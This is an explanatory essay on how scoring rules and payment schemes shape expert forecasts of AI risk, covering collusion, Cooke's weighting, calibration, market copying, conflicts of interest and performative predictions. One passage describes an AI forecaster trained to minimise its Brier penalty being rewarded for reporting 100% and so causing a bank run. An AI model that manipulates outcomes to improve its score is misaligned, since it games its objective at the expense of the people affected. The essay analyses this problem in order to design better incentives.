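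A proposed *time-weighted Brier score* makes two changes to the Brier score. A day without a forecast counts as a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question, and later days count for more than earlier ones. The recommended version gives day 200 twice the weight of day 100, on the reasoning that later errors are easier to avoid and are therefore better evidence of a forecaster's ability. In a test on 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions from a four-year geopolitical tournament, superforecasters did better under this score than under the others compared. The results also suggested that training in probability and working in teams might not improve foresight as the proposal defines it.

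Schuler and colleagues prove that the score is strictly proper. This is straightforward if the closing date is fixed, since each day's Brier score then has a fixed weight. But their formula divides by the total weight of the days the question was open, so it has the same flaw as Good Judgment Open's if the question can resolve early. In the example of a 10% risk in the first two weeks, the best report would rise from 74% to about 99%, because those weeks would have hardly any weight if the question ran for the full year. Dividing instead by the total weight of all the days up to the planned closing date solves this.

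The rising weights may also be wrong for technology risks. A regulator might need six months to act on a warning, so early forecasts matter most to it. The organiser can use constant or falling weights instead and keep the penalty for missing days, which already gives experts a reason to start early.

### When experts collude

Experts can also defeat a proper score by coordinating their reports. Suppose one expert believes 20% and another believes 80%, and the organiser pays each of them $1,000 × (1 − Brier penalty). If both report honestly, one has a penalty of 0.04 and the other 0.64, for a total of 0.68 whether or not the event happens. If both report 50%, the total is always 0.50, and the organiser pays them $1,500 between them instead of $1,320, a gain of $180.

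Reporting 50% is worthwhile for both experts only if they make a side agreement. Each expects $840 from an honest report, because each believes their own forecast, but only $750 from reporting 50%. They can agree that whoever's honest forecast was on the wrong side of 50% will pay the other $300. The one who was right then receives $1,050 instead of $960, and the one who was wrong receives $450 instead of $360. Both are $90 better off whether or not the event happens, and the organiser sees two experts who agree on 50%.

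The trick works because the Brier penalty grows faster than the error, so two medium errors add up to a smaller penalty than a small one and a large one. If any two experts both report the average of their forecasts, their joint penalty falls by half the squared difference between those forecasts. For forecasts of 1% and 10% on the AI incident, the saving is about 0.004, or $4. Experts therefore have little reason to collude on a single rare risk, but an intermediary that submitted forecasts for many experts on many questions could make a steady profit. Chun and Shachter described this possibility in 2011 and showed that experts with different beliefs can make a guaranteed gain under the usual strictly proper mechanisms.

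Scoring experts against each other only partly protects against collusion. Relative scores such as Metaculus's Peer score add up to zero, so the panel as a whole can't gain by colluding, but two members can gain at the expense of a third. In an event lottery with three experts, the two who believe 20% and 80% would raise their joint chance of winning the point by three percentage points if both reported 50%. In a contest with one question and one prize, they could do better by reporting 0% and 100%, since one of them would be certain to beat every honest rival.

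Freeman, Pennock, Peters and Waggoner found partial solutions to collusion in 2020. Neyman and Roughgarden then showed that an organiser can completely prevent experts from colluding for a guaranteed gain, while keeping honesty strictly optimal for each expert. Under their contracts, a group's total payment depends only on the average of its reports, so the group gains nothing by moving its reports closer together while keeping the same average. Any change in the average makes the group worse off under at least one outcome.

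A simple contract that prevents certain gains gives each expert the penalty

(own error)² − (sum of the others' errors)²,

where an error is the distance between report and outcome. The expert can't affect the second term, so the honest report is still optimal. Suppose a third expert reports 50% alongside the two who believe 20% and 80%. If the event happens and everyone was honest, the first two have penalties of 0.64 − 0.49 = 0.15 and 0.04 − 1.69 = −1.65, for a total of −1.50. If both report 50%, each has a penalty of 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, and the total is again −1.50.

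This protection makes an expert's payment depend heavily on other people's mistakes, which is hard to explain and may seem unfair. The range of possible penalties also grows with the square of the panel's size. With ten experts it is 82 times as wide as for the plain Brier score, so keeping payments within the same limits makes the incentive for honesty 82 times weaker. The contract also prevents only collusion that guarantees a gain. Three experts who all believe an incident has a 3% chance could still agree to report 100%, and each would have a much lower penalty if there were no incident, which they think is 97% likely.

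Most organisers would do better with simpler precautions. They can keep the list of panel members private, collect forecasts separately and keep payments for accuracy too small to make side agreements worthwhile. A flat fee removes any profit from colluding. But banning conversation would be a mistake, because experts who compare evidence may honestly come to agree. An organiser can't tell from the reports alone whether two experts who both give 50% have persuaded each other or made a deal.

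## Choosing and weighting experts by their past scores

An organiser who pays a flat fee and awards no prizes can still use scores to decide how much to rely on each expert. A plain average gives a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. Analysts of technological hazards have long used an alternative called the *classical model*, which Roger Cooke set out in 1991. Experts answer test questions from their own field alongside the questions of interest. The organiser knows the answers to the test questions, or soon will, and uses them to weight each expert. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

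### Cooke's classical model

For each test question, the expert states the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of a quantity. These divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, measure the mismatch between the expected shares *p*ᵢ and the actual shares *s*ᵢ over *n* questions as

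2*n* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ).

The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. It is near 1 for a good match and near 0 for a bad one. The *information score* measures how concentrated the expert's forecasts are compared with an even spread over a background range that the organiser chooses. If the four ranges take up shares *r*ᵢ of the background range, the score is Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ), averaged over the questions. The expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.

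Suppose two experts answer ten test questions, each with a background range of 0 to 100. The true answers are 10, 25, 35, 42, 48, 52, 58, 65, 70 and 75. For simplicity, each expert gives the same three quantiles for every question.

| | Cautious expert | Confident expert |
|---|---|---|
| Quantiles | 20, 50, 80 | 40, 50, 60 |
| Answers in each range | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Mismatch | 1.50 | 15.01 |
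| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Share of the weight, no cut-off | 98.7% | 1.3% |

The confident expert has five times the information score, but six of the ten answers fell outside this expert's ranges, when only one should have. Any cut-off above 0.0018 would set this expert's weight to zero.

The weights are proper in a limited sense. As the number of test questions grows, an expert who considers the answers independent gets the highest expected weight by reporting honestly. This guarantee applies to the expert's probabilities averaged over all the questions, not to each answer separately. It also requires a cut-off, but the theory doesn't determine where to put it. With only ten questions, experts may still gain by misreporting. Someone who thinks every answer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 would honestly report 5, 50 and 95,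 but this gives an information score of zero and therefore no weight, while a narrower range might get some.

Luck also strongly affects the weights. A perfectly calibrated expert's calibration score is roughly equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If two such experts have the same information score, there is about a one-in-three chance that one will get at least three times the weight of the other.

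Nane and Cooke compared several ways of combining experts' forecasts, using 6,761 forecasts that 526 experts made in 49 studies. The table gives the median result across the studies. The last column shows the average error of the median forecast, as a percentage of the true value.

| Combination | Calibration score | Information score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.29 | 0.49 | 84% |
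| Cooke's weights, no cut-off | 0.39 | 0.71 | 65% |
| Cooke's weights, best cut-off | 0.55 | 1.00 | 74% |
| Cooke's weights set for each question, best cut-off | 0.64 | 1.09 | 60% |
| Only the expert with the lowest error | 0.02 | 1.85 | 54% |

Cooke's weights beat equal weights on all three measures, but the comparison is biased in their favor. Nane and Cooke calculated the weights and chose the best cut-offs using the same questions on which they tested the results, so the bias affects even the row without a cut-off. They say that calibration is usually somewhat worse on new questions.

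There is better evidence that some experts are consistently more accurate than others. Nane and Cooke shuffled the answers among the experts in each study 1,000 times, which removes any lasting difference between people. In 38 of the 49 studies, the real calibration scores varied more than they typically did after shuffling. But differences between questions can matter much more. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, they explained 55% of the variation in where the true answers fell within the experts' distributions, while differences between experts explained 2%.

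An organiser of an AI panel would need test questions whose answers the experts can't look up, which are hard to find in a field that publishes results so quickly. The test questions should also resemble the ones the panel is meant to answer, because an expert who gives good quantiles for benchmark scores may still be unable to tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

### Splitting a score into calibration and refinement

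Cooke's method measures calibration and information separately, whereas a proper score combines them. To see how, group an expert's yes-or-no forecasts by the stated probability. If the expert said *q* and the event happened in a fraction *f* of those cases, the average penalty in the group is E(*q*; *f*), in the notation used earlier for expected penalties. We can write this as

E(*q*; *f*) = [E(*q*; *f*) − H(*f*)] + H(*f*).

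The bracketed term is the *calibration* part, the extra penalty from saying *q* instead of *f*. The second term is the *refinement* part, the penalty that would remain if the expert had said *f*. For the Brier score, these are (*q* − *f*)² and *f*(1 − *f*). The averages of the two parts over all groups, weighted by group size, add up to the whole score. Meteorologists and statisticians first derived this split for the Brier score, and *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2025) gives it for every proper rule.

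Nane and Cooke use an example to argue that proper scores can reward the wrong expert. Two experts each give a probability of rain for each of 1,000 days, using 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95% for 100 days each. The first expert is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it rains on 1 of the 100 days given each probability below 50%, and on 99 of the 100 days given each probability above 50%.

| | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
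|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0 | 0.1675 | 0.1675 |
| Second expert | 0.0776 | 0.0099 | 0.0875 |

The second, badly calibrated expert has a much better Brier score and also a better logarithmic score. Nane and Cooke take this as a reason not to weight experts by such scores. But the second expert separates wet days from dry ones almost perfectly, and anyone with the record could correct the forecasts by reading those below 50% as 1% and those above 50% as 99%. Nobody can improve the first expert's forecasts this way.

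The correction needs a long record for each stated probability. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, warn that such splits suit repeated forecasts of one type of event and don't carry over easily to tournaments with mixed topics. A panel that asks a few questions each about chips, benchmarks and incidents has this problem.

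### Calibration without knowledge

Rewarding calibration alone would give experts a reason to hide what they know. For example, an expert might have said 80% ten times, with only six of the events happening, and now be certain that ten other events will happen. If they do, saying 80% for all ten would bring the record to 16 out of 20, which is perfect calibration. Under the Brier score, each of these false reports would receive a penalty of 0.04, while an honest report of 100% would receive none.

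In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can become calibrated in the long run, whatever happens. The forecaster must choose some forecasts at random. If the method were predictable, an opponent who controlled the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast chance of rain was below 50% and keep it dry the rest of the time.

A simple version of the method uses only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each one, the forecaster tracks the surplus, the number of events that have happened minus the number the forecasts implied. If some forecast has a surplus of exactly zero, the forecaster uses it. Otherwise, 0% must have a positive surplus and 100% a negative one, so the sign must change between two neighbouring forecasts. The forecaster picks randomly between these two.

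Suppose 6 events happened after ten forecasts of 40%, two more than expected, and 4 happened after ten forecasts of 50%, one fewer than expected. The forecaster now chooses the next forecast at random, saying 40% with probability one third and 50% with probability two thirds. If the event happens, the record at 40% gets worse if the forecast was 40%, and the record at 50% improves if it was 50%. If the event doesn't happen, the effects are reversed. The expected harm and benefit nearly cancel in both cases, so the errors grow much more slowly than the number of forecasts. The forecaster can make the remaining error as small as they like by choosing from more closely spaced probabilities.

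Other tests have the same weakness. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that if a test over a fixed period almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster can also pass it almost every time by suitably randomising their forecasts. His result applies to tests that pass or fail one forecaster alone. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2008 that comparing the likelihoods two forecasters gave to the observed outcomes can reveal which one is informed, unless their forecasts are nearly the same. An organiser can make this comparison with total logarithmic scores.

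Foster and Hart, in the June 2026 version of their paper, proved that a forecaster who is calibrated under the Brier score is also calibrated under every bounded proper rule. This holds because the calibration part of the score under any such rule is at most a multiple of the square root of the calibration part of the Brier score. An organiser therefore can't defeat the Foster–Vohra method by measuring calibration with a different bounded rule. The logarithmic score is unbounded, so the result doesn't cover it.

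Foster and Hart show that when a scoring rule comes from a decision, its calibration part equals the decision-maker's *regret*, the loss they could have avoided by responding differently to each stated probability. Someone who acts on calibrated forecasts therefore has little regret in this sense, whatever the decision, as long as the stakes are bounded. They may still lose a lot if the forecasts contain little information.

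Foster and Hart also study *calibeating*, which means scoring at least as well as another forecaster would if all of that forecaster's calibration error were removed. One method is to look up how often the event happened when the other forecaster gave the same forecast in the past, and to forecast that frequency. When the second rain expert says 25%, someone using this method soon forecasts 1%. The method works under every proper rule whose penalties change at a limited rate as the forecast changes. But calibeating someone under the Brier score doesn't in general guarantee calibeating them under other rules, because a forecaster can improve refinement under one rule and worsen it under another.

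### Copying a market price

A forecaster can also get a good score by repeating the price on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. This can be honest, because someone who sees a price of 5% and has no better information should probably believe 5%, and a proper scoring rule rewards them for reporting that belief. But the organiser could have read the price for free, and if several experts copy it, averaging their forecasts counts the same information several times.

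An AI model has scored well on ForecastBench by giving forecasts close to the market prices it was shown. Half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and competitors on its main leaderboard see the price or crowd forecast. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the best score of any model on these questions. Its forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the prices shown, and it gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

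In August 2026, Dominus, a pseudonymous author, calculated what score a forecaster would get by copying alone. The scores are on the Brier Index, where higher is better and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster | Brier Index, market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
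| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI, the highest-ranked AI system | 76.6 |

ForecastBench's own models would have done better by submitting the market price unchanged. Of 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none scored significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi AI and the superforecasters each beat the market in a test without this correction. Dominus argues that the uncorrected tests are fair for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

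The benchmark's documentation supports the basis of this calculation. Bastani and colleagues say that the prices shown are typically ten days old by the forecasting deadline, and that ForecastBench uses the market's Brier score to adjust scores on these questions for difficulty. But neither source can show how a system arrived at its forecasts. As Dominus notes, a system whose forecast is close to the price may have copied the price shown, copied a newer one or worked independently.

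Copying complicates the claim that AI systems now match superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the difference between Cassi AI and the superforecasters was not statistically significant. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute had collected the human forecasts only once, in July 2024, from people working largely alone, and that nobody had examined whether the top systems were copying. The institute acknowledges that comparisons with the 2024 forecasts become less reliable over time, and plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

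An organiser can remove the reward for copying the market by paying experts for the difference between the market's penalty and their own, so that a copier earns nothing. As with Metaculus's Peer score, honest reporting remains optimal, provided the organiser records the market price before the expert answers. But an expert who believes 3% when the market says 5% expects to beat the market by only 0.0004 under the Brier score.

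A forecaster can score worse than the market and still provide new information. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, found that the system did slightly worse than prices on busy markets, but that a weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, did better than either. *TimeSeek* (2026), another study of AI forecasters, found that they did best relative to the market when its price was near 50%. Dominus found the same pattern on ForecastBench, where half the market questions had prices within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%. An organiser who wants new information should therefore ask about events for which the market is uncertain or no market exists.

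### How experts have scored on AI questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the longest record of expert forecasts about AI considered here. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put 172 questions to 169 superforecasters and specialists in various risks, with some questions about outcomes as distant as 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

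| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so they provide much less evidence than that.

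The specialists' advantage on AI didn't extend to other topics. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the specialists were further off. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. The specialists may have been more inclined to expect progress in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

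Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't beat extending the trend.

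The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began in 2025, so its record is much shorter. In a survey that closed in December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI model's score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, so the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or higher.

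This was a large error, but a reader pointed out in the comments that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. When the experts answered, each of the top four models had solved one problem, and between them they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore solved only two more problems than the earlier models had together.

These records can't yet show whose forecasts of long-run risk deserve more weight. The institute compared the tournament participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant. Accuracy and views on risk may be unrelated, or 38 questions may be too few to reveal a link, especially since it can take hundreds of independent questions to tell which forecasts of rare events are more accurate. The tournament also scored people on predicting each other's answers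 to the long-run questions, but those scores don't show who is right about the risks.

The resolved questions also test only part of the judgement needed for a long-run forecast. An expert who underestimated benchmark scores has reason to expect powerful AI sooner than before. But the risk of a catastrophe also depends on whether safeguards fail and how governments respond, and accurately forecasting a score on a mathematics benchmark doesn't show that an expert understands either.

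More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The specialists gave this a probability of 9% and the superforecasters 1%. The result will favour the specialists by 9 to 1 if he has, but the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 if he hasn't.

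## Experts who gain from the forecast or can affect the outcome

Bostrom could settle that question himself by choosing whether to make the statement. If he were on the panel, he could report 100% and then make the statement. Most experts can't control the outcome, but many would still gain from a high or a low forecast. Proper scoring doesn't guarantee honesty from either group.

### How far an outside stake moves a forecast

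Suppose an expert pays *b* dollars for each unit of Brier penalty and gains *k* dollars from somewhere else for each unit of reported probability. A unit is the whole distance from 0% to 100%, so a *k* of $400 means $4 for each percentage point. An expert who believes *p* and reports *q* expects a net gain of

*kq* − *b*[(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)].

Raising *q* slightly brings in *k* per unit and costs 2*b*(*q* − *p*) per unit. The two balance at

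*q* = *p* + *k*/(2*b*).

With *p* = 3%, *b* = $1,000 and *k* = $400, the expert gains most by reporting 23%. Compared with reporting 3%, this adds $40 to the expected penalty and brings in $80 more from outside.

An expert who wants the risk to look smaller needs a much smaller incentive. If the expert gains 60 cents for each percentage point taken off the forecast, the best report is 0%. That report earns the expert $1.80 and loses 90 cents in expected penalties.

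For other smooth proper rules, the 2 in the formula becomes the weight *w*(*q*) that the rule gives to decisions with a threshold of *q*:

*q* − *p* = *k* / (*b* × *w*(*q*)).

Under the logarithmic score this weight is about 34 at 3%, so at the same $1,000 per unit the expert reports 4.8%. But even with forecasts clipped at 0.1%, the logarithmic penalty can reach 6.9 units, so this expert could lose $6,900. If the organiser limits the loss to $1,000, the price per unit falls to about $145 and the expert's best report rises to 65%.

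| Outside gain per percentage point | Brier, $1,000 per unit | Logarithmic, $1,000 per unit | Logarithmic, maximum loss $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 5% | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| $1 | 8% | 3.3% | 8.2% |
| $4 | 23% | 4.8% | 65% |
| $10 | 53% | 17% | 86% |

With the maximum loss fixed at $1,000, a small stake distorts the forecast less under the logarithmic score than under the Brier score, but a large stake distorts it much more. The logarithmic score's weight is high near 3% but falls to 4 at 50%, so once a stake is large enough to push the forecast out of the low range, the score does little to stop it from moving further through the middle.

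Under either rule, the distortion depends on the ratio of *k* to *b*, and few organisers can set *b* high enough to keep it small. For an employee with $2 million of shares in an AI company, *k* would be −$2,000 if each extra percentage point in a published forecast lowered the share price by a thousandth of one percent. With *b* at $1,000, that would lower the forecast by 100 percentage points, so the employee would report 0% whatever they believed. Prediction markets face the same problem. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* cites a 2025 study by Rasooly and Rozzi in which manipulated market prices persisted for 60 days, especially in markets with few traders.

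### Taking the stake out of the payment

Outside stakes often come from a decision that the forecast triggers. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless the forecast probability of rain is too high, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner.

Suppose a regulator will order an audit if the forecast for the AI incident is 5% or more. The expert believes the probability is 3% but owns part of an auditing firm and would gain $30 from the audit. Under a payment of $1,000 × (1 − Brier penalty), reporting 5% instead of 3% lowers the expected payment by only 40 cents, so the expert reports 5%.

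Boutilier proposes deducting from the expert's payment whatever the expert gains from the decision. Here the organiser pays the usual amount, minus $30 if the regulator orders the audit. The deduction cancels the gain, so the expert is left with an ordinary proper score and has a reason to report 3%. Boutilier calls this a *compensation rule* and proves that every proper way of paying an expert with a stake in the decision is a proper score minus the expert's gain from that decision.

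The scheme must offer enough money for the expert to take part. If the audit were worth $5,000 to the expert, the expert would have to pay about $4,000 after an audit. An expert who expected the regulator to order the audit anyway would do better to stay out of the panel. To prevent this, the organiser must guarantee experts at least as much in total as they would get from their favourite decision. This can require paying the entire difference between their favourite and least favourite decisions. Boutilier therefore recommends experts whose interests are small or match the decision-maker's, or employees whom a manager can require to give a forecast.

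The organiser must also know what each decision is worth to the expert under each outcome. The expert doesn't need to know how the regulator decides. The organiser can simply announce the score and promise to subtract whatever the expert gains from the decision, provided the expert can later check what the decision was. A regulator could instead keep its 5% threshold secret and pay no compensation, but Boutilier shows that this reduces the incentive to misreport without removing it.

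If the organiser knows each of the expert's possible benefits only to within a range of width δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. The limit falls to δ if the organiser always uses the same point in each range, such as the midpoint. Under the Brier payment, misreporting by *d* costs the expert $1,000 × *d*² on average. So if the organiser uses midpoints and δ is $10, no expert will misreport by more than 10 percentage points.

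Even a distortion of that size can be expensive for the regulator. Suppose the audit costs $50,000 and would prevent a loss of $1 million, so the threshold is 5%. An expert who believes the probability is almost 15% might report just under 5% for a gain of less than $10. The regulator would then skip an audit worth nearly $100,000 more than it costs.

Boutilier proves that the penalty for misreporting needs to be steep only near the thresholds where decisions change, and steepest where a wrong decision costs most. In the extreme case, the organiser puts all the weight on the 5% threshold and still limits penalties to $1,000. Reporting a probability on the wrong side of 5% then costs the expert about $10.50 for each percentage point between their belief and the threshold. With a δ of $10, only experts within one percentage point of 5% would be tempted to misreport, and the regulator's expected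 loss would stay below $10,000. The organiser would learn only which side of 5% the expert is on, so it may want to add a small Brier payment to elicit the probability itself.

### When the forecast decides which option gets tried

Experts can have a reason to steer a decision even if they don't care which option is chosen. Suppose a regulator asks one expert about two repairs to a faulty AI system, tries the one with the better forecast, and pays the expert according to the Brier score for that repair alone. The expert believes that repair A has a 50% chance of working and repair B a 5% chance. If the expert reports this honestly, the regulator tries A, and the expert's expected payment is $750. If the expert instead says that A can't work, the regulator tries B and never tests the false forecast for A. The expected payment rises to $952.50 because the expert is more certain about B's outcome.

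Chen, Kash and colleagues describe the same problem with several experts in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. A project manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish on time. She runs a prediction market on each and cancels the market on the one she doesn't hire. The prices give developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%, so the expert can profit only by correcting A's price. If the expert reports both beliefs honestly, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing. If the expert corrects A's price but also pushes B's below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert gets paid for the correction.

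Chen and colleagues restore the expert's incentive to be honest by having the manager choose partly at random and dividing each score by the probability of the choice she made. If she hires the developer with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other developer 5% of the time, any score on the other developer is multiplied by 20. That score applies only one time in 20, so its expected value is the same as if she were certain to hire that developer. The expert's expected score no longer depends on whom she favours, so the expert gains nothing by influencing her.

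They also prove that strict propriety is impossible unless every option has some chance of being chosen. If the manager will certainly not hire A, the expert's forecast about A can't affect the expert's expected payment, so the expert has no reason to prefer an honest forecast. Giving worse options a smaller chance improves decisions but makes payments more extreme. If an option has a 0.1% chance of being chosen, the organiser has to multiply its score by 1,000, which turns a possible loss of $1,000 into one of $1 million.

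This condition is awkward for safety decisions because a regulator would sometimes have to leave an AI system running after a forecast of disaster, just to give the forecasters a reason to report honestly. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) offers a partial solution that uses several experts, so the decision-maker can randomise over only some of the options and never has to risk a catastrophic one. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes to avoid randomisation by using other experts' answers in place of the outcomes nobody sees.

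A decision-maker who wants only a recommendation can more simply pay the expert a share of the result. If the expert on the two repairs receives $1,000 when the chosen repair works and nothing when it fails, recommending A is worth an expected $500 and recommending B $50. The regulator gets the right repair, but the expert has no reason to state A's probability accurately as long as it is stated as higher than B's.

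### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A published forecast can also change the probability of the event it describes. McCarthy assumed otherwise in his 1956 paper on scoring rules, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out, and most later work has kept the assumption.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that a forecast cannot affect the outcome. Let *f*(*q*) be the probability the expert would give the event once the forecast *q* is public. A forecast is a *fixed point* if *f*(*q*) = *q*, meaning that the expert still considers it accurate after people have reacted to it. This is the natural standard of honesty here, because the expert has no single belief to report until the forecast is public.

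Suppose a regulator takes more precautions the higher the forecast of an AI incident is, so that

*f*(*q*) = 3.5% − *q*/6.

The only fixed point, where the report equals the resulting probability, is 3%. If the expert instead reports 8.9%, the regulator does more and the true probability falls to 2.0%. The expected Brier penalty is then 0.0245, compared with 0.0291 for the honest report. The forecast is less accurate, but the event is easier to predict, which lowers the expected penalty by more than the inaccuracy raises it.

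For the Brier score, setting the slope of the expected penalty to zero gives

*q* − *f*(*q*) = *f*′(*q*) × (*q* − ½),

where *f*′ is the slope of *f*. The right-hand side is the influence of the forecast multiplied by its distance from 50%. Rare events are almost as far from 50% as possible, so even a little influence matters. If it took 20 extra points in the forecast to lower the risk by one point, an expert whose fixed point was 3% would still report 5.1%. When a higher forecast makes the event more likely, as a warning about a bank can, the sign changes and an expert forecasting a rare event reports too low a figure.

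A forecast with more influence on the outcome can produce worse results. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers of the forecast decide whether to withdraw their money. The example uses an *f* with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Their formula implies that the report with the best expected Brier score is 100%, which makes a run 94.6% likely. Its expected penalty is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for honest forecasts of 10% or 90%. Training a system to minimise its Brier penalty would therefore reward it for causing the run.

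Switching to another proper rule doesn't solve the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule fails for some *f*, even when there is just one fixed point and a change in the forecast changes the resulting probabilities by a smaller amount. Under mild assumptions about *f*, the report with the highest expected score is almost never a fixed point. In 948 simulated questions with five possible outcomes, the distance between the reported and resulting probabilities averaged 0.10.

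If the organiser knows a limit on how much the forecast can influence the outcome, a scoring rule for yes-or-no questions can make the expert's best report as close to accurate as the organiser likes. The rule's weights on different thresholds must grow or shrink exponentially. To keep the error in the regulator example down to one percentage point, the weight has to fall by a factor of 28 between thresholds of 0% and 20%, and about 17 million between 0% and 100%. The expert would then report 3.9%, which would make the true probability 2.9%. Such weights may be tolerable if everyone agrees that the risk is small. For questions in general, Oesterheld and colleagues consider it unrealistic to pay an expert millions of dollars for accuracy on probabilities near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy on those near one half. They also prove that no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small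 when there are three or more outcomes.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits of the expert to the model and finds a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate. A panel can get much of the benefit by publishing only its average forecast. With 100 members, each has a hundredth of the influence of a single expert, and the gap in the regulator example shrinks from nearly 7 percentage points to less than a tenth of a point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for prediction markets in which every trader is small. Alternatively, the organiser can ask for one forecast that assumes the regulator steps in and another that assumes it doesn't. But only one of them can be scored against an outcome, which brings back the project manager's problem.

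### Causing, preventing or hiding the outcome

An expert may be able to affect the event directly. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) gives two examples. A market on terrorist attacks might encourage terrorism, and a company's internal market on a product launch might encourage sabotage.

Experts have more reason to interfere with the outcome when they are paid for disagreeing with the crowd and being right, because they can also earn that payment by making the crowd wrong. Consider an engineer who believes the AI incident has a 3% chance but could cause it unnoticed. Under the Brier payment, an honest report is worth $970.90 on average, and reporting 100% and then causing the incident is worth $1,000, only $29.10 more. If the organiser instead pays for improvement on a market price of 3%, to stop experts copying the market, an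 honest report earns nothing, but the engineer could earn $940.90 by reporting 100% and causing the incident. On a betting market, an engineer who spent $1,000 on tickets at 3 cents each and then caused the incident would receive about $33,000.

Shi and colleagues call a payment scheme *principal-aligned* if it gives nobody a reason to harm the organiser. For a yes-or-no question, this means that no report should earn more after an incident than without one. The organiser can achieve this by adding $1,000 to every Brier payment if the year passes without an incident. This bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so honest reporting remains optimal. With the bonus, an expert who reports 100% receives $1,000 either way and has nothing to gain from sabotage.

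Every expert is due the bonus in almost every year. In an ordinary market based on a scoring rule, each trader in effect pays off the one before, so the organiser's maximum loss doesn't grow with the number of traders. Shi and colleagues prove that this saving disappears under a principal-aligned scheme, where *n* experts cost roughly *n* times as much as one in the worst case.

The same bonus makes concealment more attractive. If an incident is confirmed, an expert who reported 3% receives $940 less under the plain Brier payment and $1,940 less with the bonus. The larger difference gives experts a good reason to prevent an incident if they can, but it also gives those who can't prevent one more reason to hide it. Because the question asks about public confirmation, an expert receives the same payment whether the incident was prevented or hidden.

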